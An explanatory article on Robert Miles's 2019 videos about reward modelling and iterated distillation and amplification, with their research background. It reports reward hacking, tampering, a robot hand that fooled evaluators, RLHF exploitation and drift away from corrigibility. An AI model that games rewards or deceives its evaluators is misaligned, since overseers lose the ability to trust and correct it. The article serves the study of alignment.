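# Robert Miles's 2019 videos on reward modelling and iterated distillation and amplification

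## Robert Miles and the problem his two videos address

Reward modelling and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) are two methods for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In reward modelling, a system learns to predict human judgements, and its predictions then serve as the training signal for a second system. IDA alternates two steps. Amplification gets better answers from a system by giving it more time, more copies or a human who splits up the task. Distillation trains a fast system to reproduce the output of that slower, more capable process. Both methods belong to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems whose goals match those of the people they are meant to serve. In 2019 Robert Miles, who explains AI safety research on YouTube, made a video about each method.

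### Miles as an explainer

Miles studied computer science at the University of Nottingham. He runs his own YouTube channel, makes videos for the computing channel Computerphile, and records the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, an audio version of the research digest by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He spends most of his time on his own channel, which he described to the podcaster Ben Byford in *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (2021) as "aimed a bit more at the general public".

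In *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), an interview with Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Miles explained why he chose YouTube. He said that people discussing an idea tend to credit the most prestigious source they plausibly can, naming a book when they only read a summary or watched a video. Low-status media therefore shape opinion more than people's accounts suggest, and Miles concluded that researchers neglect YouTube, partly because they lose some status by using it. He also worried that he might do harm by explaining the subject badly, but he went ahead because he thought somebody would make such videos anyway, perhaps with less care.

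Donations and grants mean that Miles does not have to chase views. In September 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports small projects on long-term risks, reported a $60,000 grant to him. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the decision, praised Miles for addressing future researchers and for presenting alignment as a technical problem. Habryka also noted that average views per video had grown about fivefold since an earlier grant and that videos now usually passed 100,000 views. He guessed that more than 15% of the people who had come across alignment in the previous year might have done so through the channel. That guess comes from a supporter, but it gives some idea of why the accuracy of these videos matters.

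### The two videos and their sources

The video on reward modelling is "Training AI Without Writing A Reward Function, with Reward Modelling". The other is "How to Keep Improving When You're Better Than Any Teacher - Iterated Distillation and Amplification".

The first video's title relates to two pieces of research. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out reward modelling as a research programme at the AI company DeepMind. A year earlier, researchers had shown the basic method working in video games and simulated robots. Miles probably drew mainly on those earlier experiments. The 2018 programme extends the method through recursive reward modelling, in which AI helpers trained by reward modelling help people judge the next, harder task. In January 2021 Miles told Byford that he still hoped to make a video about recursive reward modelling.

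The second video presents a scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano. The video's closest written counterpart is Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A later guide to the scheme, *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, describes both Cotra's post and Miles's video as easy to understand, limited in scope and not very detailed.

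In the two printed interviews from 2021, Miles explains the underlying ideas. He gave them more than a year after the videos, so his wording on screen may differ. The research papers remain the authoritative source on how the methods work.

### Writing the goal down

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that gives each situation or action its numerical reward. The policy is the function by which the system chooses its action in each situation. If r(s, a) stands for the reward that action a earns in situation s, training searches for the policy with the largest expected total of

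r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + r(s₃, a₃) + …

over the steps of the task. (Engineers often shrink the later terms, so that rewards far in the future count for less.) Nothing outside this sum affects the search. If the designer cares about something that r leaves out, a policy that destroys it scores as well as a policy that preserves it.

In a game, the score can often serve as r. Most tasks outside games have no score, and Leike and colleagues name the lack of suitable reward functions as one obstacle to using reinforcement learning on real problems. They attribute part of the difficulty to the user having only an implicit understanding of the task.

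In the interview with Greenberg, Miles gives the example of a company owner who has an AI system maximise one number, the balance of a bank account. The system predicts how much money each possible course of action will leave in the account, and takes the one with the highest prediction. The owner also cares about staying alive and about their family's welfare, but the balance measures neither. Miles argues that because money, time, matter and energy are limited, the system could almost always sacrifice something else for a slightly larger balance. A very capable system will find far more of these trade-offs than a weak one, and it has no reason to stop making them.

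Greenberg proposed the obvious fix of asking for a million dollars and no more. The system's goal is then the balance or one million, whichever is smaller. Miles replied that endlessly many courses of action reach the cap, including theft and hacking, and the goal doesn't rule these out. He added that the cap doesn't remove the pressure to maximise, because a real system is never certain of the outcome and has to work with expected values. If a plan brings in the full million with probability p and otherwise nothing, its expected value is p × $1,000,000, which stays below the cap as long as p is below 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 is still worth $9,000 to the system, so it might aim for a billion to be safe, or build machinery to check the balance over and over.

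Patching the goal each time it goes wrong does not help much either, though Miles says that people often design reward functions this way. If you protect the 20 things that matter most to you, the 21st "is still fair game".

Miles admits that this is a thought experiment and that no real system is a perfect maximiser. He claims that the closer a trained system comes to that ideal, the more serious these problems become. Much weaker systems already show the pattern. Lecturers on Stanford's artificial intelligence course CS221 use an example that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark published at OpenAI in 2016. Researchers wanted a program to win a boat race but trained it to collect points, and it found a loophole that let it collect many points without making any progress in the race. Getting high reward without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking.

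People make the same kind of mistake when they give the rewards themselves. In one experiment, participants were asked to teach a virtual dog to walk to a door without treading on flowers. Most gave it a positive reward for walking on the path, a negative one for stepping on flowers and a positive one for reaching the door. Under those rewards, the dog's best policy is to walk back and forth on the path for ever. The scheme that works includes a small penalty for each step on the path, which few people would think to use to encourage a dog.

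Shah explained on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL that such failures generally happen because a reward function has to be right in every situation that could arise, and no designer has checked them all.

### Demonstrating the task

A person who cannot define a task may still be able to perform it. Imitation learning trains a system to copy what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the person's actions, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a system on that function. An imitator will usually be about as good as the person it copies, while a system trained on the right reward function might find better ways to achieve the person's goal.

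Inferring people's goals from their actions requires an assumption about how the two are related. Miles told Byford that the inference works best if the person is rational, because one can then compare what they did with what someone with a given goal would have done. But real people make mistakes. Miles gives the example of a cyclist who attempts a trick, flies off the bike and lands face down. A learner has to work out whether the cyclist wanted to land that way or was trying to avoid it, and a recording of the movements alone may fit either reading.

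Teaching by demonstration also requires someone who can do the task. DeepMind reports using human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Few people could control the robot's joints well enough to demonstrate one, but anyone can watch an attempt and judge whether it looks like a backflip.

### Judging the result

The remaining option is to use human judgement, and Miles explains its appeal by comparing the reward function to a program that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A programmer could try to write the rules by hand, starting from the colours of the pixels, but Greenberg recalled that people tried this for a long time and largely failed. Anyone can recognise which animal is in a picture, though, so people label many pictures and a machine learning system uses the labels to produce the program.

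A reward function is also a program, one that separates outcomes people want from outcomes they do not want. Miles suggests collecting examples of both, having people judge them, and training a system to predict how a person would judge a new case. This system, called a reward model, replaces a hand-written reward function. People can judge the examples without knowing what their judgements are based on, just as a child can recognise a cat without being able to define one. The method therefore does not require anyone to spell out the implicit understanding that Leike and colleagues describe.

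Jan Leike has since made the broader claim that checking work is easier than producing it, and in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he extended it to academic research, including alignment research. An audience member gave an example from cryptography, where producing a valid digital signature is very hard without the secret key but anyone can verify one. Research is less clear-cut because a flawed experiment can look convincing for years, so the advantage of checking probably varies a good deal between fields.

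Miles himself pointed out an important limit to the comparison with cats and dogs. A picture classifier sorts the pictures it receives, whereas a system that acts on a reward model searches for whatever the model rates highest, which is more like searching for the most dog-like image possible. That search leads away from the examples people have judged, towards cases where little evidence supports the model's predictions. This is called distribution shift, a change that puts a system in situations unlike those it was trained on. Miles told Byford that a powerful AI would also cause this shift simply by acting, because a world that contains it differs from the world in which people gave their judgements. He therefore prefers methods in which the system keeps learning from people while it works to methods in which it learns the goal once and is then deployed.

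### When nobody can judge

Human judgement is also expensive. Miles told Greenberg that if somebody has to follow a cleaning robot around and grade everything it does, you might as well pay that person to do the cleaning. A reward model reduces this expense because it can do the grading in the person's place most of the time.

Reward modelling helps less with tasks that people can't judge reliably. Miles mentions a mathematical proof so long that no human has time to check every step. The plans of an AI system that runs a company could be just as hard to assess, since the consequences might take years to appear. Greenberg raised a worse possibility, that a system graded by people might learn to trick them into believing it had done well. If the graders could not distinguish the trick from real success, training would reward both, and a reward model built on their verdicts would learn to predict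 approval of both.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably unaided. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the problem as supervising AI on hard tasks. He considered this more or less equivalent to the usual description, supervising an agent smarter than ourselves, but found it clearer.

Miles doubted that having a second AI system watch the first would achieve much. If the designers do not know whether the first system is safe, they do not know whether the second is safe either. A narrower watcher that understands only a small range of situations would be easier to trust, but he expected that the general system would move the conflict into situations the watcher does not understand. He was more hopeful about arrangements in which a human judges a smaller question. In AI safety via debate,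 for instance, one AI expert defends a long proof and another attacks a particular line of it. The human judge then has to assess only that line, because an error there makes the whole proof wrong.

IDA also tries to extend human judgement, but mainly by dividing the work. In the title of his video on IDA, Miles describes the problem as how to keep improving when you are better than any teacher. The program AlphaGo Zero did this in the board game Go by learning from its own search through possible moves, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. OpenAI presents amplification as a way to train systems on tasks "beyond human ability to directly perform or judge", with people supervising indirectly through an iterative process. Reward modelling in its basic form, by contrast, is meant for tasks where people can still recognise a good result.

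## The reward modelling video: learning a goal from human judgements

In the title of his 2019 video, Miles describes reward modelling as training AI "without writing a reward function". The reward comes instead from a reward model, here a neural network trained on people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already turned the idea into a working procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where people compare two attempts rather than grading one, and keep doing so while the system learns.

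### From two clips to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in a video game or a simulated robot body, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise predicted reward. In the second, a program shows a person pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The third process fits the reward model to all the answers so far and passes the new version to the policy.

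The policy starts by moving at random, so no early clip shows anything like success. The person only has to say which of two clips comes closer to the goal. As the policy improves, the person compares better attempts, and the reward model has to learn finer distinctions.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them. Raters need some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which judging time grew roughly in line with length.

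To learn from a comparison, the reward model has to turn its rewards into a prediction about the person. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose R₁ is 3 and R₂ is 1. Then P = 20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72), or about 0.88. Only the difference between the two sums matters, so clips with totals of 103 and 101 would give the same probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

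The penalty for a prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If the person picks the second, the loss is −ln 0.12, or 2.13. A tie counts as half of each, which gives 1.13. Minimising the loss for a tie brings the two clips' totals closer together. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to minimise the sum of these losses over all the comparisons.

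People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random, which changes the 0.88 in the example to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or 0.84. The adjustment matters most when the gap is large. Under the plain formula, one slip on a pair with a gap of 20 would add 20 to the loss and could distort the whole fit. With the adjustment, P cannot rise above 0.95, so no single answer can add more than about 3.

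To make better use of people's time, the researchers also trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, used them to predict the results of many possible comparisons, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

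To measure how well this works, the researchers used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had reward functions, which they hid during training and used afterwards to score the results. They also removed less obvious hints. Robot simulations often end when the robot falls over, for example, which would give away part of the task. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm made most of the comparisons after reading a one- or two-sentence task description, spending three to five seconds on each comparison. The researchers repeated the training with an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and also ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

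On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 answers from the artificial judge, the learned reward worked slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest this is because a learned reward also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success, so the policy gets useful feedback earlier. On a task with a robot called Ant, the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their answers worked significantly better than the artificial judge's.

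The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. On BeamRider and Pong, a system trained on the artificial judge's answers matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning. In Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. A system that explores at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. DeepMind called the eventual result superhuman.

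Qbert was the clearest failure. With human answers, the system never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because such short clips are confusing in this game. DeepMind's announcement reports that the method also failed altogether on Breakout. The paper's account is less negative. With the artificial judge, the system scored 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough answers, though it never matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Every result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

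The backflip is a different kind of test because it had no ready-made reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the simulated robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, each providing at most one bit. Making the comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip. The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, so it doesn't show that a novice could have taught the robot.

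They taught two other new behaviours the same way. A two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons trained the system to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

These figures address Miles's worry about the cost of human judgement. DeepMind estimated that people reviewed only about 0.1% of the system's behaviour. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the feedback further would bring diminishing returns.

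The saving is limited, however, because people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning and then trained the policy on the finished reward model. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. As the policy changed, it reached situations that nobody had judged. DeepMind explains that the reward model can overestimate rewards in such situations, and training then pushes the policy towards whatever the model overrates.

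### Five obstacles to harder tasks

Leike and colleagues started from these results and asked what could stop the method from working on harder tasks. They named five challenges and discussed ten possible remedies, which they presented as directions to explore.

One challenge is the amount of feedback required. A complex task has more details for people to convey, so the feedback may cost more than any realistic budget allows. A reward model could learn some of these details from existing films and writing, which contain a lot of information about what people want. The researchers estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes on the Internet Movie Database, some 500,000 hours, would cost about $50 million. People could also give feedback at several levels, such as on a novel's spelling and its plot.

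Instructions in ordinary language are another way to save effort. *VLM-RM* (2023) replaced the comparisons with CLIP, a model already trained to match images with text. The reward measured how well a picture of a simulated humanoid matched a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One sentence per task was enough to train the humanoid to kneel, do the splits or sit in the lotus position, and larger models gave more accurate rewards. The method depends on what the model has learned about the words, so behaviours that are hard to describe in a sentence may still need human comparisons.

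Leike and colleagues call the distribution shift behind the Pong failure the challenge of feedback distribution. A reward model should be accurate even in situations that the policy has never visited, because it must steer the policy towards the good ones and away from the bad ones. Continued feedback helps, and so would a model that could estimate its own uncertainty and refer unfamiliar cases to a person. The researchers warned that the uncertainty estimates available in 2018 were not good enough to do this reliably.

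Leike and colleagues divide reward hacking into gaming and tampering. A system games the reward when it finds behaviour that the reward model wrongly rates highly. It tampers with the reward when it interferes with the feedback, the code or the stored reward. Better feedback can correct a mistaken rating, but tampering bypasses the reward model, so preventing it may also require more secure software and hardware. The system could also plan ahead and rate each possible future with its present reward model. It then gains no advantage by planning to alter the reward model, because the unaltered model rates that plan.

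Some outcomes are so bad that a system must not cause them even once. A cooking robot, for example, should not have to poison someone to learn not to use poison. Large penalties may not be enough, because a larger reward later could outweigh them, and Leike and colleagues suggest blocking certain actions outright. They also suggest having people judge situations before they occur. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (December 2019) presented a method of this kind for systems that begin without knowing how their environment works or where the dangers are. People give feedback on imagined behaviour, so a mobile robot can learn to avoid a ditch without first driving into one.

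Even a perfect reward model would not guarantee good behaviour, because training can fail to find the policy that the model rates highest. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap. Rewards may be too rare to learn from, for example, or the system may stop exploring too early. One proposed remedy is to train other systems to search for weaknesses, as security teams do when they attack their own networks. People would then review each failure and add it to the training data, but this again increases the amount of feedback needed and might make the approach impractical.

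### Where Miles expects learned rewards to fail

Leike and colleagues considered reward gaming "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". Much of what Miles said about learned rewards on Clearer Thinking in 2021 concerns the same weakness. He explained it with a well-known image recognition experiment. A classifier identified a picture as a panda with a probability of about 60%. Researchers then added a faint, carefully calculated pattern that looked like static. People still saw a panda, but the classifier reported a gibbon with a probability of more than 99%.

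Miles was worried that a very small change from the training data could produce a completely wrong answer, and that the altered panda probably scored higher as a gibbon than any real gibbon the classifier had seen. A policy trained on a reward model may find inputs like the altered panda before it finds what people actually want. Leike and colleagues point out that a policy has less freedom than a researcher who can edit pixels, because it has to create the misleading input through its own actions.

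Miles connected this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An exam can be a fair test of what students have learned until they start preparing for the exam rather than the subject. Similarly, a reward model may predict people's judgements well on ordinary behaviour but badly on behaviour that training has selected for its high score. Miles added that learning systems often do well between the examples they have seen but can go badly wrong far outside them. One reason is the design of many neural networks, whose output tends to continue in a straight line far from the training data, so the predicted reward for an extreme situation can grow without limit.

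In an experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in Atari games. They froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new system from scratch. During training, the predicted reward kept rising while the true game score collapsed. In a separate check on nine games, the learned reward followed the true score closely in some, such as Beamrider and Hero, and poorly in others, such as Breakout and Private Eye.

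This supports Miles's worry about Goodhart's law, but freezing the reward model is close to the worst case. When people keep giving feedback, they can mark down a trick soon after the policy discovers it. This finding fits Miles's preference for systems that keep learning from people. It is an open question whether these corrections would keep up with a much more capable system. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* considers a proposal to correct any misalignment by letting users' satisfaction continually adjust a reward function, and argues that it will not work.

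Continued feedback doesn't help either if the people giving it are wrong. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators approved, and the reward model correctly learned to predict their approval. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the error. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

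Miles returned to this example in a later animated film he narrated. The film presents human feedback as another imperfect stand-in for the real goal, because training will produce a system that fools the evaluator if that is easier to learn than doing the task. The system does not need to intend to deceive anyone, and the robot hand was not aware of being watched. The white lines worked because someone noticed the trick and knew what the evaluators could not see. A similar fix may be hard to find for a task that nobody fully understands.

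### Reward models in language models

The method came into everyday use with language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request instead of clips of a robot. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. The method suits this task well because a formula for helpfulness is as hard to write as one for a backflip, but almost anyone can say which of two short answers is more helpful.

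Teaching slides from UT Austin (2023) trace the development through Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work on fine-tuning language models and Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarising texts. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022. On TalkRL, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman discussed how the company used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The slides describe RLHF as an important step in training interactive models such as ChatGPT.

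Reward hacking also appeared in language models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that developers can't run RLHF for very long because the language model soon learns to exploit the reward model. He blamed the objective, which is based on what looks good to people rather than on whether the answer solves the problem. This is a practitioner's observation, not a measurement, but it describes the same pattern as the frozen reward models in Atari. Researchers can tell when training on a game has gone too far because they can see the true score start to fall. Developers may find this much harder to tell with summaries or jokes, which have no true score.

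Reward models were still standard teaching material in 2026. In *Q&A 1*, Nathan Lambert (2026) describes a course on RLHF for students beginning a PhD or master's degree in AI. The outline places reward models in the core training pipeline and lists over-optimisation (training too hard against an imperfect reward) among the practical concerns. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives one reason the problem persists. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, but they need it to produce a good language model, and accurate predictions don't guarantee that.

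Developers can avoid learned rewards when a computer can check the result, as it can with many mathematical answers and programs, but much useful work cannot be checked this way. Will Brown, who leads applied research at Prime Intellect, gave a 2026 talk on such tasks. His topics included reward hacking and alternatives to a fixed check, such as language models that act as judges and rubrics that break a good answer down into separate criteria. Using a model as a judge reduces the human work further, but the model still predicts what a good answer looks like, and the system in training can learn to exploit its mistakes.

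## The iterated distillation and amplification video: improving beyond the teacher

A reward model can only be as good as the judgements it learns from. In his other 2019 video, Miles asks how a system can keep improving once it is better than anyone who could teach or judge it. Go-playing programs already do this. Chi Nguyen, who wrote the guide *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, recommends Miles for a visual explanation of one of them, AlphaGo Zero.

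### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned without any records of human games and beat AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best human player. A perfect player would follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. No computer can do this for Go, so AlphaGo Zero combines two imperfect ways of choosing a move.

A neural network assigns each possible move a probability based on the board position, much as an experienced player sees at a glance which moves are worth considering. A tree search uses these probabilities to choose which moves to try, explores some of the likely continuations and selects the moves that turned out well. The search is much slower than the network but chooses better moves, so it amplifies the network. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices directly, which is the distillation step.

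Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1, but the search finds a strong follow-up and raises the figure to 0.6. Training pushes the network's estimate towards 0.6. When a similar position comes up again, the network suggests the move immediately, and the search can examine the moves that follow. Each round therefore lets the search look further ahead with the same amount of computation. Improvement stops when the network already predicts everything the search would find.

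In a comment on Nguyen's guide, Christiano wrote that self-play isn't essential, since a later program, MuZero, uses the same approach in single-player games. The result of the game matters more than self-play. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) was a contest for criticisms of his scheme. A reader who responded to it pointed out that the rules of a board game determine the winner without error or uncertainty, and that nothing the program learns can change those rules. If training goes wrong, the program loses games.

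### A person and a team of copies

Cotra's summary of IDA begins with the trade-off between reinforcement learning, which can exceed human ability but may pursue a flawed goal, and imitation, which is safer but more limited. Christiano's scheme is meant to exceed human ability in small steps, each close to behaviour the teacher already understands.

Her example is a personal assistant. A person, H, first trains an assistant called A[0] to write emails and arrange meetings about as well as H would. (Cotra notes that this assumes much better imitation learning than existed at the time.) A[0] has no skills that H lacks, but it is faster, and H can run many copies of it at once. H might ask one copy to find a time for a client's team meetings, another to choose the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget, and then combine the answers. This team is slower and more expensive than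 A[0] but makes better decisions. A new assistant, A[1], learns to reproduce the team's output on its own. H then works with copies of A[1], and their output trains A[2]. In general,

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

If H always used two copies and every copy were a perfect imitation, A[0] would do the work of one person, A[1] of three, and A[2] of seven. A[10] would do the work of 2,047 people while running as a single model.

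Christiano calls the ideal version HCH, short for "Human consulting HCH". Nguyen illustrates it with a woman called Rosa, who can hand parts of a problem to copies of herself. Those copies can hand smaller parts to further copies, and so on without limit. No computer could run the whole tree of copies, but distillation can approximate its answers.

The largest difference from Go is that nothing outside the team defines success. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. Waiting to see how each design turned out would take about ten years. H could instead ask the copies how useful each design would be, what it would cost and what might go wrong. H would then have to weigh shorter journeys against, say, years of disruptive building work. No score gives the right balance,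 so the assistant has to learn it from how H combines the answers. If H weighs things badly, or the assistant learns the wrong lesson, there is no game result to reveal the mistake.

Cotra lists three conditions that seem necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for the scheme to work. Distillation must keep the new assistant aligned with its teacher. Amplification must not create harmful aims when aligned copies work together. Finally, some people must be able to raise the team's ability without limit by delegating, which depends on whether real tasks can be split up.

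### What a round gains and loses

Nguyen describes a round with a simple formula. A system starts with ability X, amplification adds a, and distillation loses d because the new system imitates the team imperfectly:

X → X + a → X + a − d

A round helps only if a is greater than d. If X is 10, a is 4 and d is 1, the team reaches 14 and the new assistant reaches 13. Ten such rounds take the assistant to 40. If d is 5, the first round leaves it at 9, and further rounds make it worse.

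The gain also has to last. Suppose d stays at 1 but a halves each round, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. The assistant goes from 10 to 13 to 14, stays at 14 for a round, then falls to 13.5. The team outperforms a single copy in every round, but the assistant stops improving after the second. Christiano and colleagues argue that teamwork need not be efficient, and that ten copies performing 10% better than one would still provide a useful training signal. By Nguyen's formula, this holds only while distillation loses less than that 10%.

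A group of weak teachers can also help train a stronger model. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained weak language models on human-level examples and combined their predictions to supervise a stronger one. The strong model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. This is only a partial test of IDA, because the student was more powerful than its teachers to begin with, and some of its gain may have come from abilities it already had.

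Ability is not really a single number either. Nguyen reports Wei Dai's worry that amplification might improve some skills much more than others. If designing nuclear weapons is easier to split into parts than finding ways for people to cooperate, a higher X could make the world more dangerous.

### The 2018 experiments

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) introduced the method as an idea "in its very early stages", with experiments only on toy problems. In each of the five problems Christiano and colleagues chose, the system received a set of facts, such as the connections between 64 points, and answered questions about them. A short hand-written program replaced H. It could look up single facts, and it split larger questions into smaller ones for the system to answer.

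| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Where is an item after k shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice, and add one if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Linked definitions | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition and ask for the value of each variable in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sums | What is the total for all entries that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
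| Shortest path | How far is one point from another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Labelled trees | Which label belongs to this point's tree? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then repeat the question from there | 20,000 |

To find an item's position after 13 shuffles, the program queries the system for the item's position after six, then for its position after six more, and looks up the last shuffle itself. The system's answers are random at first, so the program gets reliable results only for two or three shuffles, which it can work out from lookups. Once the system has learned those answers, the program can use them to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, and then eight to fifteen. Nobody gives the system the correct answer to a long question. A second model learns to imitate the program's decisions, so most of the training can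 run without calling the program. The finished system answers without splitting the question and may use a quite different method.

The researchers compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which a system trains on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but it called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, while supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more calls, because the rules for splitting a question would be far harder to learn.

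Their measurements on the shuffling task also show the loss that Nguyen calls d. The system was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate on long questions than the system was on the shorter questions they depended on, because several short answers all had to be right. These errors stayed small enough for learning to continue. In the shortest-path task, the program could also catch some of them by rejecting any suggested first step to a point that was not connected to the start. Few mistakes in judging a transport plan would be that easy to catch.

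Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, because a program did the splitting using rules they had written. They also chose sets of questions that already included all the smaller questions the program would ask. For many important applications, they expect to train a reward model on the team's judgements and have the assistant maximise it, which could introduce reward hacking at the distillation step. The experiments show that the process can be stable and efficient without an outside score, but they don't test whether it preserves alignment, because none of the tasks gave the system a chance to work against anyone's wishes.

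### Whether alignment survives each round

Miles told Clearer Thinking that he wants each video he makes to be the best one on its subject. Nguyen found Miles's IDA video clear but limited, and wrote the guide to fill the gap that it and other introductions left. Nguyen had no background in AI and spent about four weeks on the guide, though Christiano reviewed the first third to half of it. Much of the guide covers material that a short introduction has little room for, such as how alignment could be lost between rounds and Christiano's proposed safeguards.

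A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each round preserves alignment with probability 0.99, the rounds are independent and nothing repairs a failure. The probability that alignment survives 50 rounds is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

With a probability of 0.999 per round, the result is about 0.95. Real training would not divide into separate rounds, since Christiano expects amplification and distillation to run simultaneously throughout. But the calculation suggests that a long process needs either extremely reliable steps or some way to correct mistakes.

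Christiano hopes corrigibility will fix the problem. A corrigible system tries to help its user and keeps the user in control, which includes letting the user correct it. A mostly corrigible system should help people find its remaining faults, so later versions might become more corrigible. Nguyen describes a possible failure in which a system that seeks approval discovers that slightly careless work is quicker and earns more approval, then becomes more careless until it is unsafe.

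One proposed safeguard is to have several copies solve the same problem and check each other. If each of three copies fails independently with probability 0.01, the probability that at least two fail is about 0.0003. If that were the failure rate for a whole round, the probability of preserving alignment through 50 rounds would be about 0.985. Checking everything this way would triple the work, and copies of the same model are likely to share many of their mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

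Voting does not help with an input that misleads every copy in the same way, like the altered panda picture that Miles described. Christiano proposed handling such inputs by showing each copy only a small piece of the information. A copy that sees a few words at a time might be much harder to manipulate than one that reads the whole internet.

A team of safe copies might still be unsafe. Nguyen summarises an argument by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that if a team is far more intelligent than its members, the extra intelligence must come from the way they interact. An interaction powerful enough to do that might also make the team incorrigible. Christiano agrees that a large organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned. He thinks the person who splits up the task has to phrase the questions carefully. "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" is a bad question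 because it encourages the team to ignore everything except speed. H should ask for the pros and cons of each method at the same time.

### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

Christiano's contest offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Wei Dai (2018) won half the money for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Dai questions the plan to show each copy only a little information. A translator knows far more about a language than they could explain, and they use this knowledge by reading whole sentences in context. Much of it becomes useless if they see only isolated fragments. Dai thinks knowing how to be helpful works the same way. A person builds a picture of the user, works out what an ambiguous request probably means and balances it against the user's other wishes, mostly without knowing how they do it.

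A system that learns only from small pieces would therefore interpret requests too literally. Christiano had already accepted that splitting tasks this finely would lose some abilities, and suggested that the system could recover them by consulting outside sources, including people. Dai replied that the same problem would arise when the system consulted people. Showing them large amounts of material risks manipulating them, but showing them small amounts again fails to draw on what they know.

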